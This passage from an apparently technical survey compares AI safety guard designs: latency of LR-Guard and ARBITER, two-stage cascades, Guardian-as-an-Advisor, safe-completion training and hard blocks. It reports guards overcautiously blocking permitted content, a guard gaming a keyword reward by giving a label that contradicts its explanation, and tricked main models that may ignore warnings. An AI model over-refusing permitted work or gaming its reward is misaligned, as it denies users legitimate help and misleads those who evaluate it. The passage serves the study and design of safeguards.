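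LR-Guard replaces written reasoning with 32 learned tokens. It has one adapter for verdicts and another that writes out reasoning on request, starting from the first adapter's stored keys and values. LR-Guard learned from ARBITER, a guard that always writes its reasoning. Islam and colleagues measured the time per message on one H100 processor, both for single messages and for batches of 50, which gives an idea of how much time an explanation takes.

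| Output | One at a time (ms) | In batches of 50 (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| LR-Guard, verdict only | 70 | 25 |
| LR-Guard, verdict and the unsafe phrases | 505 | 61 |
| LR-Guard, the same plus written reasoning | 2,800 | 145 |
| ARBITER, full output | 9,821 | 664 |

For single messages, LR-Guard takes 70 milliseconds to give only a verdict and 2,800 milliseconds, 40 times as long, when it also writes out its reasoning. If reviewers asked for the reasoning on 5% of messages, the average time per message would be $0.95 \times 70 + 0.05 \times 2{,}800 \approx 207$ milliseconds.

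The reasoning resembles what ARBITER would have written, with a semantic similarity of 0.83 to 0.89 out of 1. Like RealGuard's explanations, the reasoning doesn't establish what caused the verdict, because the adapter only learned to imitate ARBITER's text.

### A fast check on everything, a slow one on what it flags

On-demand explanations leave the verdict unchanged. A two-stage system uses the extra text to reconsider it. If the fast check costs $c_1$ per message, the slow one costs $c_2$, and the fast check flags a share $f$ of messages, the average cost is

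$$C = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

If LR-Guard's verdict is the first stage, ARBITER is the second and 5% of content is flagged, the average wait is $70 + 0.05 \times 9{,}821 \approx 561$ milliseconds, about 6% of the time needed to run ARBITER on everything. However, 95% of users wait 0.07 seconds and the rest wait almost 10. At a flag rate of 20%, the average rises to about 2 seconds. OpenAI's figure of up to 16% of compute for safety reasoning gives a company a reason to restrict the slow stage to selected content, but it doesn't measure how much the fast stage saves.

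The second stage can clear false alarms but never receives the harmful messages that the first stage missed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and the first stage flags 90 of them along with 410 harmless ones. If the second stage confirms 90% of the harmful messages it receives and 10% of the harmless ones, 81 correct flags and 41 false ones remain. Precision rises from 18% to 66%, but recall drops from 90% to 81%. A developer can protect recall by lowering the first stage's threshold, but this sends more messages to the slow model and raises the cost.

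The second stage must also be better than the first at judging the cases it receives. ARBITER would be a poor choice after LR-Guard, because the two are about equally accurate, and reasoning has brought little or no gain in comparisons of guards trained on the same labels. A larger model, or one that can apply a long conditional policy, has a better chance of correcting the first stage's mistakes.

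A single model may be able to give verdicts both with and without reasoning. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) describes a guard trained on examples of which half had reasoning and half had only the label, with a special token to indicate which was wanted. When asked for only the label, this guard had an F1 score 1 to 3% higher than a guard trained only on labels. DT-Guard did slightly worse when half of its examples contained reasoning, so the benefit isn't assured. But even without a gain in accuracy, a developer would need to store and update only one model.

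### Advice instead of a block

An "unsafe" final verdict from any of these guards still leads to a block. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, argue that blocking often goes against the service's own rules. For example, a creative-writing assistant may allow romantic scenes that a cautious guard would block. Their system instead passes the guard's warning to the main model, which decides how to reply.

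The guard, GuardAdvisor, gives each message a label and a short explanation. If it labels a message plainly harmless, the message goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the system places the explanation before the user's message and sends both to the main model. The system also does this for some harmless messages, such as those with many typing errors or those that ask for something a language model cannot know.

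GuardAdvisor first learned to imitate labelled examples with explanations, which made it overcautious. It classified 97.8% of harmful messages correctly but only 69.0% of harmless ones. Reinforcement learning on more varied and balanced data brought these figures to 86.0% and 95.1%. With an early reward based on matching keywords, the guard could label a message harmful while explaining why it was harmless, so the team switched to a reward from a judge model, which also required the label and explanation to agree. The final average, 90.5%, is almost the same as WildGuard's and Granite Guardian's, although those two had to give only a binary label.

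A judge model then compared replies from GPT-4o-mini with and without the advice. For messages with typing errors and similar noise, it preferred the reply with advice in 63% of cases and the one without in 34%. For messages that tested honesty about the model's limits, the figures were 69% and 28%. The quality of the advice matters, because advice from GPT-4o made replies to noisy messages worse more often than better.

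Both comparisons use harmless messages, so they don't measure how often the main model still helps with a harmful request after a warning, which is the main risk of replacing a block with advice. The paper's case for less over-refusal also relies on two worked examples, a romantic scene and a question about reproductive health. A refusal rate on a set such as OR-Bench would be much stronger evidence.

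Huang and colleagues estimate the cost from average times for each part. GuardAdvisor took 22 milliseconds. Llama 3.1 8B, as the main model, took 842 to reply to a harmless message and 443 to reply to a harmful one. In their simulation, the main model answers every message once and answers the harmful ones again with advice. If 5% of messages are harmful, the extra time is

$$22.1 + 0.05 \times 442.9 \approx 44 \text{ ms}$$

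on an average of 822, or 5.4%. With Qwen2.5-7B as the main model it is 6.1%.

These figures leave out false alarms and the harmless messages that receive advice. If 5% of the harmless messages also needed a second reply, the extra time would be about 84 milliseconds, or 10%. The second reply to a harmful message may also take longer than the first, since a careful partial answer is usually longer than a refusal. But a service that waits for GuardAdvisor before starting the main model needs only one reply per message.

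### Judging the reply instead of the request

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August of that year. Earlier training taught a model to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. This works badly for questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses, such as how much energy it takes to ignite a firework. A full answer may help someone do harm, while a refusal withholds help from people with an ordinary reason to ask.

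Safe-completion training calculates the reward by multiplying a reply's helpfulness score by its safety score, so an unsafe reply gets no reward, however helpful it is. Suppose a full technical answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.2 and 1, and general guidance without the dangerous details scores 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.2 and 0.6, so training favours the guidance. OpenAI reports that the method made replies to dual-use questions safer and more helpful, and that the remaining failures were less severe.

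Guardian-as-an-Advisor also aims for a partial, careful answer, but it uses a separate model that a developer can add to an existing service. Safe-completion training changes the main model, so it adds no second model to each conversation, but the developer can't make the service stricter by adjusting a threshold.

A service can still place a guard after such a model if the guard recognises safe answers to dangerous questions, but many guards don't. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports results on SEval2.0, which tests whether guards let constructive replies through while still flagging harmful ones. F1 on the replies was 25.7 for WildGuard, 75.5 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 80.8 for the larger YuFeng-XGuard. YuFeng-XGuard's score may be inflated, because its training included such replies and the benchmark comes from the S-Eval family, which supplied much of its data.

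### The case for a hard decision

Software can store a fixed verdict with its score, count how often each category occurs and compare the verdicts with human labels. If moderators find too many errors, the developer can move the threshold and calculate how the verdicts on past messages would change. Advice and safe completions are harder to evaluate because a person or another model has to judge each reply.

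Software can also enforce a refusal verdict by stopping generation at the refusal token and returning a fixed message. In the Refusal Tokens experiment, 29 of the 1,048 replies after a refusal token were answers, and this rule would have replaced them with refusals. This kind of rule can't enforce an answer verdict, so it would not have fixed the 46 refusals that followed an answer token.

A block also works when a user has tricked the main model, because that model never replies. Advice works only if the main model follows it, and a tricked model may not. This is a strong reason to keep a block for requests where one harmful answer could cause very serious harm, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. A wrong block does more damage on topics where most alarming questions have an ordinary purpose, such as sexual health or fiction. A service can treat these two kinds of request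 differently by using category scores like YuFeng-XGuard's, blocking requests that score high for weapons and passing borderline scores for sexual content to the main model as advice.
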